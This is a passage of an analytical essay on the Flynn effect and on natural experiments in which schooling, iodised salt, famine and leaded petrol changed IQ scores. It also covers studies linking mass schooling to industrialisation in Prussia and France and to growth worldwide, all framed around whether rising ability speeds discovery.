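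*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) analysed the scores of cohorts from 1957 to 2008. It describes the test battery as unchanged, but *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* notes that the mathematics part has changed somewhat over the years. Those changes could by themselves make arithmetic scores from different decades hard to compare.

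They used two kinds of model. The first, multiple-group factor analysis, is the staged check described above, with each cohort as a group. The second, MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes"), includes the year of testing as a possible influence on the scores. The year can act through general ability, in which case all three tests should move together in proportion to their loadings. It can also affect one test directly, without moving the others.

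Scores rose until 1993, mostly because of gains on the matrices test. The later decline came from the word and mathematics tests, while matrices scores held roughly steady. Nordmo and colleagues attributed the changes in both periods to abilities specific to single tests, not to the general factor. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, reports that the loadings also shifted over the years and that the model fit unacceptably badly whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal.

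Nordmo and colleagues write in their summary that the gains do not uniformly translate into a rise in general ability. Cremieux quotes a blunter sentence from the paper, in which they write that the changes in scores "do not reflect changes in latent intelligence."

The blunter version is harder to defend. A MIMIC model has no unique solution if the year can affect general ability and all three tests freely at once. The researcher has to assume that at least one test kept its meaning, or add some other restriction, and the answer depends on that choice. In Norway, if the matrices kept their meaning, young men became much more able between 1957 and 2008. But arithmetic scores ended up lower than in 1957, according to RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a test company's summary of the study. If the arithmetic test kept its meaning, the men became less able.

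### Flynn's scientific spectacles

By the time he wrote *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn no longer saw any use in asking whether the gains were "really" gains in intelligence, because he thought the question assumed that all mental abilities must progress together or not at all. He now argued that some habits of thought had improved enormously and others had hardly changed.

Flynn's best-known example is a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. He wrote that a boy in 1900 would have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy in 2007 would say that both are mammals. The Similarities subtest gives full marks for the second answer and none for the first, though the first is true and was more useful to people who hunted. Flynn argued that the rise of science had taught people to classify the world as well as use it, and to apply logic to abstractions and hypothetical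 cases. He called this putting on "scientific spectacles." The habit of classifying raises scores on Similarities, and the habit of abstract logic raises them on Raven's matrices, which use shapes that don't represent anything.

The account also explains how g can be prominent within a generation but hard to find between generations. Flynn compared mental skills to sprinting and the high jump. At any one time, people with springy legs tend to be good at both, so a statistician would find a general athletic factor. But if young people start to find sprinting romantic and the high jump boring, sprint times will improve while jumps stay the same.

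Skills outside these habits had improved much less. Between 1971 and 2002, American pupils gained the equivalent of almost four IQ points in reading at ages 9 to 14, but almost none of that gain remained by the last year of high school. Flynn suspected that children were learning to calculate earlier without getting better at mathematical reasoning, such as seeing that "If four toys cost six dollars, how much do seven cost?" requires a division and then a multiplication. He concluded that a recent high school graduate and a grandfather with the same schooling could discuss a novel as equals. This would explain why his imaginary Dutch teacher noticed nothing, even if something important had changed.

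Some independent evidence supports him. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria questioned peasants and nomads in Uzbekistan, and reported that abstract reasoning developed along with literacy, schooling and work in the modern economy. Shalizi notes that an Uzbek peasant facing strange questions from a Communist official had good reasons to pretend not to understand, but considers the findings broadly consistent with later research across cultures.

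Flynn devised his explanation after seeing which subtests had risen, so its fit with that pattern is only weak evidence for it. Pietschnig and Voracek also cite studies that found gains in infants, who have not learned to sort animals into classes. Early education programmes might account for some of those gains, but better nutrition or health seems at least as likely, in which case scientific spectacles would explain only part of the rise in scores.

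Flynn thought this change in habits was far from trivial, because people had become much better at solving problems that nobody had taught them a rule for. Shalizi argues that many kinds of progress are difficult or impossible without habits of abstract thought. He also says that an industrial economy keeps creating and destroying jobs, so workers need general and abstract training more than a trade learned from a parent.

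But those habits were not new. Shalizi points out that medieval scholars such as Averroes and William of Ockham could easily have placed rabbits and dogs in a common class. Mass schooling spread a way of thinking that a small minority already had, which would give science many more potential recruits without necessarily making the best scientists better. Flynn also thought it was useless to teach children Raven's-type puzzles in the hope of improving their mathematics, as many American schools had done since 1991, because the large rise in matrices scores had come with almost no rise in arithmetic scores. If the improved skill doesn't carry over to mathematics, it may not carry over to much of physics or engineering either.

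### What a failed check leaves open

Citing the Norwegian study and its predecessors, Cremieux makes the much more sweeping claim that the Flynn effect largely disappears once researchers correct for changes in the tests. Cremieux also argues that the usual explanations, including education and nutrition, are incompatible with the evidence because there was no real change for them to explain.

That doesn't follow from a failure of invariance, which shows only that the scores are not comparable. In the three-part battery, general ability could really have risen by half a standard deviation between 1960 and 1990, adding 2 points on matrices and 1.5 on each of the other tests. Those two gains of 1.5 points could have been cancelled if some of the words on one test had gone out of use and schools had stopped drilling the hand calculation needed for the other. If familiarity with puzzles added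 another 2 points on matrices, the 1990 averages would be 24, 20 and 20, the same as for the cohort that had only practised puzzles.

The example needs two losses of about the right size, which favors the simpler explanation. But both losses are plausible. RiotIQ reports that Nordmo and colleagues attribute the fall in Norwegian scores after 1993 to dated vocabulary and a move away from hand calculation. Both changes could have begun well before then and hidden part of an earlier gain. RiotIQ concludes that nobody can say the young men of 1993 were smarter than their parents' generation. For the same reason, these scores can't rule it out.

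A gain can also be real without being general. A population that learns to read improves greatly at one skill, and that improvement is not an artefact of reading tests. Shalizi doubts that g deserves its special status, because any set of tests that all correlate positively will mathematically yield a general factor, whether or not a single ability lies behind it. The relevant question for an intelligence explosion is whether people became better at the work that leads to discoveries. A gain in a specific skill could make them better at that work if research depends on the skill.

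The readings differ on the first of the three links, from better conditions to greater ability. If the gains came from familiarity with puzzles, guessing and motivation, better conditions did not raise ability, and sceptics cannot cite the rise in scores as a case in which ability grew and no intelligence explosion followed. If Flynn was right, better conditions improved some kinds of thinking. The effects would then be easier to find in the number of people able to train for technical work than in a surge of genius, which fits the absence of a Dutch renaissance.

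If the scores are not comparable, tests from different decades cannot settle the matter, but natural experiments still can if both groups take the same test at the same time. Outdated words and fashions in puzzles then affect both groups alike, so they can't create a difference in scores. An extra year of school might still have taught skills that help only on one kind of test, so it matters which subtests show the gain.

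## School reforms, iodised salt and lead: deliberate gains in ability

Adults who spent longer at school score higher on intelligence tests, but pupils who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer, so the correlation would exist even if schooling had no effect on ability. A natural experiment can test whether schooling raises scores if some pupils got more of it for a reason unrelated to their ability, such as a new law or an accident of the calendar.

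### Two more years of school in Norway

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Children started at seven, so the change affected those aged about 14 to 16. More than 500 municipalities each submitted a plan and switched once a national committee approved it, so for some years a boy's schooling depended partly on where he lived. Before the reform, the academic middle schools were often too far away for rural pupils, and the main alternative was a practical course that usually lasted a year.

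Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), studied this reform using the draft-board scores of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958 and tested at about 19. They used what economists call a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose the average score rises by 1.0 point between two birth years in a town that adopted the reform between them, and by 0.4 points in a town that did not. The 0.4 points reflect whatever was raising scores everywhere, and the remaining 0.6 can be credited to the reform. Across all the municipalities in the study, the reform raised the average score by 0.6 points.

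The reform raised the average score by 0.603 points. It lengthened the average boy's schooling by only 0.163 years, or about two months, because most boys had already been staying beyond the seventh year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.7 points for each additional year. A simple comparison of men with more and less schooling gives 5.1 points a year, but about a quarter of that seems to come from abler boys staying in school longer.

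The estimate of 3.7 points per extra year depends on the assumption that the reform raised scores only by keeping boys at school for longer. On that assumption, if the boys it kept at school each stayed two extra years, they made up about 8 per cent of all boys and gained an average of more than 7 points each. But the reform also replaced a mix of courses with a standard academic curriculum, which may have helped boys who would have stayed on anyway. If so, the reform still raised the average score by 0.6 points, but the 3.7-point estimate overstates the effect of an extra year at school.

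The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 5.5 points. Varying the method moved it between 2.4 and 4.7. The low figure came from including boys in the last year before each switch, some of whom had already attended the new schools. Brinch and Galloway also tested imaginary reforms dated two years before and two years after each municipality's real switch, and found no significant effect of either. The earlier one gave a figure of −0.4 points, so scores in the reforming municipalities may have been slipping relative to the others. If so, the main estimate is too low. The estimated effect of the reform did rise, to between 0.8 and 1.0 points, when they allowed each municipality its own trend.

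Norwegian scores rose by about 1.6 points over these nine birth years, so Brinch and Galloway credited the reform with more than a third of the Flynn effect in that period. The share should be somewhat smaller, because about a quarter of the men lived in municipalities that switched before or after the period and so added nothing to the change within it. Nobody knows how much of the 1.6 points was a rise in ability, because Nordmo and colleagues found that measurement invariance fails on these tests. The 0.6 points credited to the reform are more reliable, because they come from comparing municipalities whose conscripts took the same tests in the same years.

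### A few more days in Swedish classrooms

The Norwegian study used a single combined score, so it can't show which abilities improved, but a Swedish study of conscripts can. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues, 2015) used the way the armed forces scheduled their tests. Almost every Swedish man had to spend a day at one of six enlistment centres around his 18th birthday. The centres closed over Christmas and for two months in summer, and the military had to arrange the recruits' transport. It chose each man's date from his birthday, his parish and sometimes the year he expected to leave school. Among men who were alike in those respects, the date was effectively random, so one man might take the test after several more weeks of lessons than another. Recruits who failed to turn up faced fines and eventually prison, so they had little room to choose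 their own date.

School holidays make it possible to separate the effect of lessons from the effect of growing older. A man tested two months later in spring is two months older and has had about 40 more school days, whereas a delay over the summer makes him older without adding lessons. An earlier version of the paper, Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012), analysed 128,617 men tested between 1980 and 1994. Ten more school days raised scores by 1.1 per cent of a standard deviation on a synonyms test and by 0.8 per cent on a test of technical comprehension. Ten more days of holiday had almost no effect on either score. Over a school year of 180 days, the gains would add up to about 3 IQ points on synonyms and 2 on technical comprehension.

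The men also took a logic test and a spatial test, which involved working out what solid object a flat sheet of metal would make when folded. School days had no effect on these scores, though they rose modestly with age. Twelfth-grade lessons seem to have improved knowledge and the ability to apply it, but not reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The design might miss a slow effect on reasoning, since it compares men whose time at school differs by only weeks.

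All the men were in the academic track, which only about a third of young Swedes attended. The benefit was about the same whether their grades were good or poor and whether their fathers were rich or poor. Schooling can therefore raise the scores of people who are already well educated, whereas the Norwegian reform mostly reached boys who would otherwise have left school early.

### The average across studies

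*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. It included three kinds of study and converted every result into IQ points per additional year of education.

| Kind of study | Participants | Average age at final test | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts later scores for a test taken earlier in life | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 points |
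| Uses a change in compulsory schooling, as in Norway | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 points |

Studies of school-entry cut-off dates compare children who are almost the same age but a year apart at school. A child born on the last eligible day starts that autumn, while one born the next day waits a year. One well-known study tested more than 12,000 Israeli children and found that a year of school raised their scores about twice as much as a year of age.

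These studies give the largest figure partly because they test children soon after the lessons, and often on what the lessons covered. The gain was 6.2 points a year on reading, arithmetic and other school subjects, and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that followed children into adulthood, so the advantage may fade.

Gains from longer compulsory schooling appear to last. In those studies, the effect was as large in people tested at about 71 as in people tested at 18. The effects of special preschool programmes have tended to fade by early adulthood. The gains from extra schooling may last longer because it leads to more demanding jobs, which keep the skills in use.

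The estimate of two points per year of schooling comes mainly from people who would have left school at the minimum age, and later years may add less. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains from successive years add up. Five extra years of schooling therefore may not explain ten points of the Flynn effect.

The estimate for university is even less reliable. Since nobody is required to attend, researchers compare graduates with people who didn't go but had similar scores in childhood. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, one with a true level of 115 on a bad day and the other with a true level of 105 on a good day. The more able child is more likely to go to university and to score higher as an adult, and the comparison wrongly counts that difference as an effect of university.

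Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for measurement error in the childhood test in one of the datasets that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had used, a study of British people born in 1970. They also adjusted for the coarseness of the adult test, a numeracy assessment with only 23 possible scores and limited ability to distinguish the highest scorers. The estimated gain fell from about 1 point to 0.4 points per year of higher education, and a larger share of it came in the first two years. The correction covers a single cohort and treats numeracy as equivalent to intelligence. Still, none of the other studies of higher education in the meta-analysis had corrected for error in the childhood test, so their results are probably too high as well. This revision matters more for discovery than any other,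 because most future researchers train at university.

### General ability or particular skills

The points gained at school, like those of the Flynn effect, could come from general ability (g) or from a few particular skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left this question open because nearly all of the studies they reviewed analysed separate tests and did not estimate g.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined whether education raises general intelligence (g) or only particular abilities. They studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11 in a national survey in 1947. At about 70, the participants took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities. After allowing for the score at 11, the researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the ten tests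 only by raising g. In the second, it raised g and also directly affected particular tests. The third, which had only direct effects, fitted the data best. Education was linked to higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering the details of a story. It had no detectable link with the other three, which involve holding items in mind, such as repeating a string of digits backwards.

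The result agrees with the Swedish pattern of gains on some tests and none on others, but it isn't decisive. Nobody assigned these Scots more or less schooling, and an imperfect test at 11 could cause the same error that Eriksson and colleagues found in studies of university. All three models fitted well in absolute terms, and in one check the model without g was only slightly better than the model with both kinds of effect.

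Other studies have found wider gains. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used differences in months of schooling among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, and found improvements in working memory and in both fluid and crystallised intelligence. In the meta-analysis, changes in compulsory schooling raised fluid scores by 2.3 points a year and crystallised scores by 1.0, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used reforms of the school-leaving age, and found that schooling also improved people's ability to find their way through a video game, which isn't on any curriculum. Perhaps reasoning is easier to improve in younger children than in the 18-year-olds of the Swedish study. But broad gains don't prove that g has risen, because they can also come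 from several separate skills, or from habits such as concentration that help with any test.

Brain scans have not settled the matter either. In 1972, Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born from September 1957 onwards. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* compared scans taken decades later of people born on either side of that date, and found no difference in any structural measure. A lasting improvement in general ability might have shown up on the scans, but people can learn a great deal without any change that a scan detects.

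Other recent work supports the idea that schooling raises scores, but doesn't identify what improves. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling, rather than a reform, and estimated that each year of schooling raises scores by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points. It also found an effect of similar size in the other direction, from intelligence to schooling. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* describes a 2025 study that attributes much of the IQ difference between identical twins raised apart to their education. The study can't rule out that the twin who was doing better for some other reason also stayed at school longer.

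There is therefore strong evidence that schooling raises some abilities, but weak evidence that it raises g. Even so, technical comprehension, which improved in Sweden, is a skill that engineers use.

### Iodine in American salt

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that a baby's brain needs before birth. People once got most of their iodine from local food and water, so those who lived in areas with iodine-poor soil often didn't get enough. In 1924 the Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt throughout the United States, and within a few years mothers in those areas had a cheap source of iodine.

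Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used the sudden introduction of iodised salt in 1924 as a natural experiment. Army doctors in the First World War had recorded how many recruits from each area had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid that iodine deficiency causes. Those records show where the new salt should have mattered most. The researchers then compared Second World War recruits born shortly before and after 1924. If iodine improved cognitive ability, the later-born men should have had a much larger advantage in the deficient areas than elsewhere.

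The wartime files did not include each man's test score. But the army sent a larger share of its high scorers to the Air Forces, so the researchers could use men's branch of service to infer ability. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over everyone, that is nearly 4 points, or roughly a decade of the Flynn effect.

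The exact figure is uncertain because the measure is indirect. Anything else that helped young men from deficient areas get into the Air Forces at just that time would be mistaken for an effect of iodine. But the salt almost certainly reached people. Deaths from thyroid disease rose sharply soon after its introduction, mostly among older people in deficient areas, because a sudden supply of iodine can overstimulate a thyroid that has gone without it for decades.

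### Famine and the nutrition hypothesis

The psychologist Richard Lynn argued that better diets in general, not just more iodine, had caused most of the rise in test scores. Children grew taller over the same period, which suggested that their brains had benefited too.

A wartime famine tested whether hunger before birth lowers later test scores. In the winter of 1944–45, a German blockade cut off food to the cities of the western Netherlands, and official rations fell below 1,000 calories a day, while the rest of the country had more to eat. In *Nutrition and Mental Performance*, Zena Stein, Mervyn Susser and colleagues (1972) compared the draft-board scores of about 125,000 men born around that time in famine cities and in others. Men whose mothers had starved while pregnant scored as well at 19 as the other men. Flynn later pointed out that the famine left no visible dip in the long rise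 of Dutch scores.

The famine reduced both births and the survival of newborns, and only survivors reached the draft board. If the weakest babies died, the men examined would make the famine look less harmful than it was. The blockade also lasted only months, and the children then grew up in a country with enough food. So the study is good evidence that a short period of hunger before birth does little lasting harm to test scores, but it does not cover years of poor food in childhood. It also does not conflict with the findings on iodine, because a mother can eat enough calories and still lack an essential nutrient.

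If poor diets had been holding scores down, better food should have raised mainly the lowest scores, because poor families were the most likely to lack food and their children scored lower on average. The gap between high and low scorers narrowed in Denmark and Spain, which fits this prediction, but better schooling for the weakest pupils could also have narrowed it.

Flynn accepted that better food had probably raised scores before 1950. He doubted that it was the main cause in rich countries afterwards, when few people were short of food but scores kept rising quickly. He argued that where the top half of the population gained as much as the bottom half, the nutrition hypothesis would imply that the better-off had been underfed too.

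*Requiem for Nutrition as the Cause of IQ Gains* (2009) disputed the comparison between gains in IQ and gains in height, arguing that the two trends were largely independent. Norway was a particular problem for the comparison because height had increased most among the taller half of men, while test scores had risen most among the lower-scoring half. To explain both trends, a single improvement in diet would have had to add the most height at the top of one distribution and the most points at the bottom of the other.

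These objections are strong against the claim that food caused most of the later rise, but weaker against the claim that it contributed a smaller part, since height and brain development may depend on different nutrients at different ages. The iodine study fits Flynn's dating well, because the gain it found came before 1950, when iodised salt removed a deficiency.

### Leaded petrol

From the 1920s, while diets were improving, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and cars spread it through the air and soil. Even small amounts of lead interfere with the development of children's brains. American use of leaded petrol grew until the early 1970s, then fell as new cars needed unleaded fuel. A ban on its use in road vehicles took full effect in 1996.

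In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how many IQ points Americans had lost to lead. They used national surveys of lead in children's blood for the years since the late 1970s, and estimated earlier levels from records of petrol consumption. They then used a curve from previous research to convert childhood blood lead levels into lost points. By their estimate, Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 each.

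This is a calculation, not a natural experiment, since nobody tested the IQ of the people concerned. It depends on the curve, which comes from studies comparing children with different levels of lead in their blood. The children with more lead were often poorer, and although the studies adjusted for family background, their estimates of lead's effect may include some of the effects of poverty.

Falling lead exposure can't have contributed to the Flynn effect before the 1970s, because American scores rose while exposure was getting worse. Whatever was raising them must have outweighed the damage from lead. After the phase-out, falling exposure pushed scores up instead. At the usual rate of 0.3 points a year, American scores would rise by 7.5 points over 25 years, and the removal of lead could have contributed several of those points. If so, some of the late-century gain was a recovery of ability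 that earlier generations had not lost to lead.

### Repairing a deficit and raising a ceiling

Iodised salt and unleaded petrol both raise ability by removing something that held it back. A country can make each gain only once, because when children already get enough iodine and have no lead in their blood, more iodine or further lead controls will not make them cleverer.

Removing a deficit also has a limited effect on the number of exceptionally able people. Suppose that a quarter of a population averages 85 for lack of iodine and the rest average 100, both with a standard deviation of 15. About 1.7 per cent of the population then scores above 130. If iodised salt brings the deficient quarter up to 100, the share rises to 2.3 per cent, an increase of about 30 per cent. The increase could not exceed a third at any cut-off, because the scores of the other three-quarters don't change. By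 contrast, adding 15 points to everyone in a population that averages 100 would raise the share above 130 from 2.3 to 16 per cent, a sevenfold increase. There is no record of iodised salt or unleaded petrol producing a gain of that kind.

The example also shows that repairing a deficit can help bright children as well as the least able. Iodine deficiency depended largely on the soil, so in deficient areas it held back bright children along with everyone else. Some of those bright children would have become researchers if their mothers had used iodised salt.

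Schooling is harder to classify. Norway's reform was mainly a repair, because it gave early leavers what other pupils already had. But Swedish pupils in the academic track were still improving in their twelfth year, and a government can always add another year. The limits are that every extra year delays the start of a career and, if Eriksson and colleagues are right, a year at university adds only a fraction of a point.

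### What became of the people who gained

For gains in ability to lead to discoveries, some of the people who gained would have to invent things or do research. Most follow-up studies have looked at money and health. In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared Americans exposed to iodised salt before birth with slightly older people who were not, in states with more and less iodine deficiency. Income rose by 11 per cent, the share of people in the labour force by 0.68 percentage points and the share working full time by 0.9 points. Young women accounted for most of these changes. The higher incomes suggest that the gains in ability were useful outside tests, but they don't show what kind of work people did.

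*Estimating returns to education using the genetic lottery* (2026) estimated that each extra year of schooling raises earnings by about 8 per cent. Results on health are mixed. *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* (2026) found effects close to zero on hospital stays, diagnoses, weight and self-rated health at every age. *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk* (2026) used the British school reform of 1972 and reported that education reduced dementia.

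Where extra schooling raises both IQ and earnings, the higher IQ may not cause the higher earnings. A longer education also brings qualifications, contacts and a wider choice of jobs. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points gained at school themselves improve later life.

None of these studies counted patents or scientific papers, but the Norwegian data suggest that the reform did little to increase the supply of researchers. It had added 0.163 years to the average man's education by the age of 19 and 0.172 years by the age of 30, so it barely increased the time men spent in higher education. Boys who would have left school at 14 were better educated and scored higher on the draft board's tests, but few of them can have gone on to university because of the reform.

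## Mass schooling and industrial growth in Prussia, France and worldwide

A reform that adds two months to the average boy's schooling is too small to visibly affect a country's technology. Schooling varied much more between the counties of nineteenth-century Prussia. In 1816 the least-schooled county enrolled 3 per cent of children and the best-schooled 95 per cent. Over the following decades, all the counties had access to the same new machines from Britain. If educating whole populations speeds up technical progress, the well-schooled counties should have advanced faster.

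### Britain's head start

Britain fits this idea poorly. It industrialised first, yet its primary schools still enrolled only 11 per cent of children in 1855, according to figures cited in Squicciarini and Voigtländer's *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2014). De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf recount that during England's Industrial Revolution, male literacy stagnated, average years of secondary schooling fell and the share of unskilled workers rose. The economic historian Joel Mokyr concluded that England led the world "despite, not because of, her formal education system."

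Some of the best-schooled places did badly economically. Nearly all Scandinavians could read by 1800, but their economies fell behind. The German state of Württemberg had higher and more universal literacy than any other European economy before 1800, but Ogilvie and Küpker found in *Human Capital Investment in a Late-Developing Economy* that its literacy had nothing to do with economic growth. Older people there were less literate than younger ones, which the researchers took as a sign that few people needed their schooling at work.

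Becker, Hornung and Woessmann argued in *Education and Catch-Up in the Industrial Revolution* (2011) that Britain is the wrong place to look for education's effect on industrial growth. In their view, Britain had to invent the new technology, whereas every other country could copy it. They took this distinction from a 1966 model by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, in which education helps people understand and adopt what others have already invented.

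A simple version of the model shows why the distinction matters for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the leader's technology stands at 100 and a follower's at 50, and the follower closes 2 per cent of the gap each year. It gains 1 point in the first year and grows by 2 per cent. If better schools double the rate at which it closes the gap, it gains 2 points and grows by 4 per cent. But once it has reached 90, it gains only 0.4 points a year with the same schools, which is growth of less than half a per cent. Because the follower's growth slows as the gap narrows, growth can keep accelerating only if someone raises the leader's 100, which economists call extending the technological frontier.

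### Factories in Prussian counties

Becker and colleagues linked census records for 334 Prussian counties in 1816, 1849 and 1882. They measured schooling by enrolment in elementary and middle schools and, for the later period, by adult literacy. They measured industrialisation by the share of a county's population who worked in factories or, in 1882, in manufacturing generally.

Comparing schools with factories in the same year would be misleading, because factories also affect schools. A mill may draw children out of class, or make a town rich enough to hire teachers. The researchers therefore used enrolment in 1816, about twenty years before Prussia began to industrialise, as an instrumental variable, meaning that they counted only the differences in later schooling that the 1816 figures could predict.

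Many of the early differences came from accidents of history. In Pomerania, counties that had belonged to Prussia since 1720 enrolled 72 to 77 per cent of their children. Across the river Peene, where Sweden had ruled until 1815 and had trouble collecting taxes, enrolment was 17 to 34 per cent.

In 1849, each extra year of average schooling raised the share of the population working in factories by 0.18 percentage points, a tenth of the 1.8 per cent then employed there. In 1882, a ten-point rise in the literacy rate raised manufacturing employment by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.6 per cent. By these estimates, if every county had been as badly schooled as the worst-schooled ones, industrial employment would have been a third lower in 1849 and more than two-fifths lower in 1882.

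The effect was clearest in industries such as paper, rubber and food. It was absent in textiles, where new machines developed gradually from old ones and employers relied more on child labour. Upper secondary schools and universities made no difference, though at most 5 per cent of young people attended upper secondary school.

An instrument from 1816 rules out factories as the cause of the schooling, but not an older factor that favoured both. A county with capable officials, for example, might have had good schools in 1816 and attracted factories later. Becker and colleagues adjusted for looms, towns, paved roads, mining and much else, and the 1849 estimate rose. They also followed each county over time, which removes the influence of its permanent characteristics. The effect remained, but it fell by more than half and was only borderline significant when they combined this method with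 an instrument. They acknowledged that they could not establish causality beyond doubt.

*A replication of "Education and catch-up in the Industrial Revolution"* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. After correcting what it calls a specification error, it found that educating the general population had, if anything, a negative effect on Prussian industrialisation. The dispute is about how to account for regional differences and whether the instrument is valid. Becker and colleagues had controlled for distance from Berlin and London, and for the western and Polish areas, and their result held. But researchers can control for region in many ways, and even the sign of the estimated effect seems to depend on which they choose.

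Whichever side is right, the outcome measured is employment, so a worker who tends a loom copied from Lancashire counts the same as one who improves it.

### Literacy and patents

By the 1880s Prussia had largely caught up with Britain and had overtaken it in chemicals and electrical engineering, so its patents from these years come closer to measuring work at the technological frontier. In *The Role of Human Capital and Innovation in Economic Development*, Cinnirella and Streb (2017) compared Prussian counties' patents from 1877 to 1890 with their literacy in 1871.

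Most patents are worthless, but researchers can identify the valuable German ones by how long their owners renewed them. The annual renewal fee rose from 50 marks at first to 700 in the fifteenth year, and owners gave up 70 per cent of patents within five years. Cinnirella and Streb counted only the 1,740 patents that lasted at least ten years. They also counted secondary-school pupils and master craftsmen. Many historians credit the craftsmen's practical knowledge with the first Industrial Revolution.

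The table gives their estimates, converted into multiples, from a model that includes both literacy and craftsmen. The average county was 84 per cent literate, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

| Valuable patents | One standard deviation more literacy | One standard deviation more master craftsmen |
|---|---|---|
| Held by independent inventors | × 1.5 (could be chance) | × 1.2 |
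| Held by firms | × 4.0 | × 1.0 (could be chance) |
| In metalworking, machine parts and steam boilers | × 1.8 (could be chance) | × 1.4 |
| In chemicals and electrical engineering | × 2.7 (borderline) | × 1.2 (could be chance) |

Cinnirella and Streb interpret this as a transition in which craftsmen still mattered to lone inventors in the older trades, while literacy had become important to firms in the new science-based industries. The contrast between industries is weaker than it looks, because the ranges of plausible estimates overlap almost entirely. Only about 20 counties had any valuable patents in chemicals or electrical engineering, so the true multiple for literacy in those industries could be anywhere from just under 1 to about 8. For machinery, the range is about 0.5 to 7.

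The study has no instrument for patents, and Cinnirella and Streb say they have not identified the direction of causality. Firms that did research may have settled in counties because they were literate, or their profits may have paid for the schools. Large firms also recruited research staff from all over Germany, so a chemist whose patent was credited to one county may have learned to read in another. The county did supply the literate workforce around the chemist. At the chemical company BASF, the number of chemists, clerks and technicians grew tenfold between 1876 and 1900.

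### Subscribers to the Encyclopédie

In France, Squicciarini and Voigtländer tried to separate the knowledge of a small elite from the literacy of everyone else. They used sales of the *Encyclopédie*, Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert's reference work on the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A relatively cheap edition appeared in 1777–79, though it cost a carpenter about half a year's wages. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of sales, which records 7,081 subscriptions in France.

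The researchers had population figures for 193 French towns, 85 of which had subscribers. Strasbourg had about one subscriber for every 2,000 inhabitants, and Valence one for every 60. The researchers measured literacy by the share of men in each region who could sign their marriage certificates. Subscriber density and literacy were uncorrelated, so they could estimate the effects of each separately.

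The researchers used population growth as a sign of prosperity because they had no output figures for individual towns. The average town grew by about 45 per cent between 1750 and 1850. A town with many subscribers for its size (at the 75th percentile of those that had any) grew by about 35 per cent more than a comparable town with none. Higher literacy at the start brought no extra growth.

Their case for a causal link rests mainly on timing. From 1700 to 1750, before French industry took off, the towns that would later have many subscribers grew hardly any faster than the others. If these towns had been livelier places all along, they should already have been growing faster. Since the edition came out after 1750, growth might still have created the demand for it, so the researchers repeated the test with scientific societies founded before that date. Towns with such societies also grew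 faster once industrialisation began. Total book sales did not predict growth, so a general taste for reading doesn't explain the result.

They also examined a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847. Firms were more productive in places that had once had many subscribers, but only in industries where British inventors were taking out many patents, not in older ones. An owner who followed the science was presumably better able to choose a new machine and run it properly.

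Knowledge is hard to separate from money and connections, however. The list names booksellers, not their customers, but a separate record of 137 subscribers survives for Besançon, and half of them were nobles or clergy. The presence of noble families did not by itself predict growth, so wealth alone was probably not enough, but it may have been necessary. A town can also grow by attracting people from its neighbours, in which case France as a whole gained less than the comparison between towns implies.

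Still, regions with more literate men had taller conscripts, a common sign of better living standards, both before and after industrialisation. Regions with more schooling also had higher wages in the nineteenth century. Squicciarini and Voigtländer concluded that ordinary schooling made workers more productive with existing methods, while the elite introduced new ones.

### Schooling worldwide since 1960

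Poor countries greatly expanded their schools after 1960, which let economists test the link between schooling and growth on a much larger scale. In "Where Has All the Education Gone?" (2001), the economist Lant Pritchett compared the growth of schooling in each country's workforce with the growth of its output per worker and found no association between them. Bollettino ADAPT's *The wheels of change* counts Pritchett among the economists who argue that huge investments in education have had little or no effect on growth.

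Pritchett suggested several possible reasons. Educated people may have gone into jobs that paid well but produced little, such as posts in a bloated or corrupt bureaucracy. The supply of educated workers may have grown faster than demand. Or the schools may have been so bad that pupils learned almost nothing.

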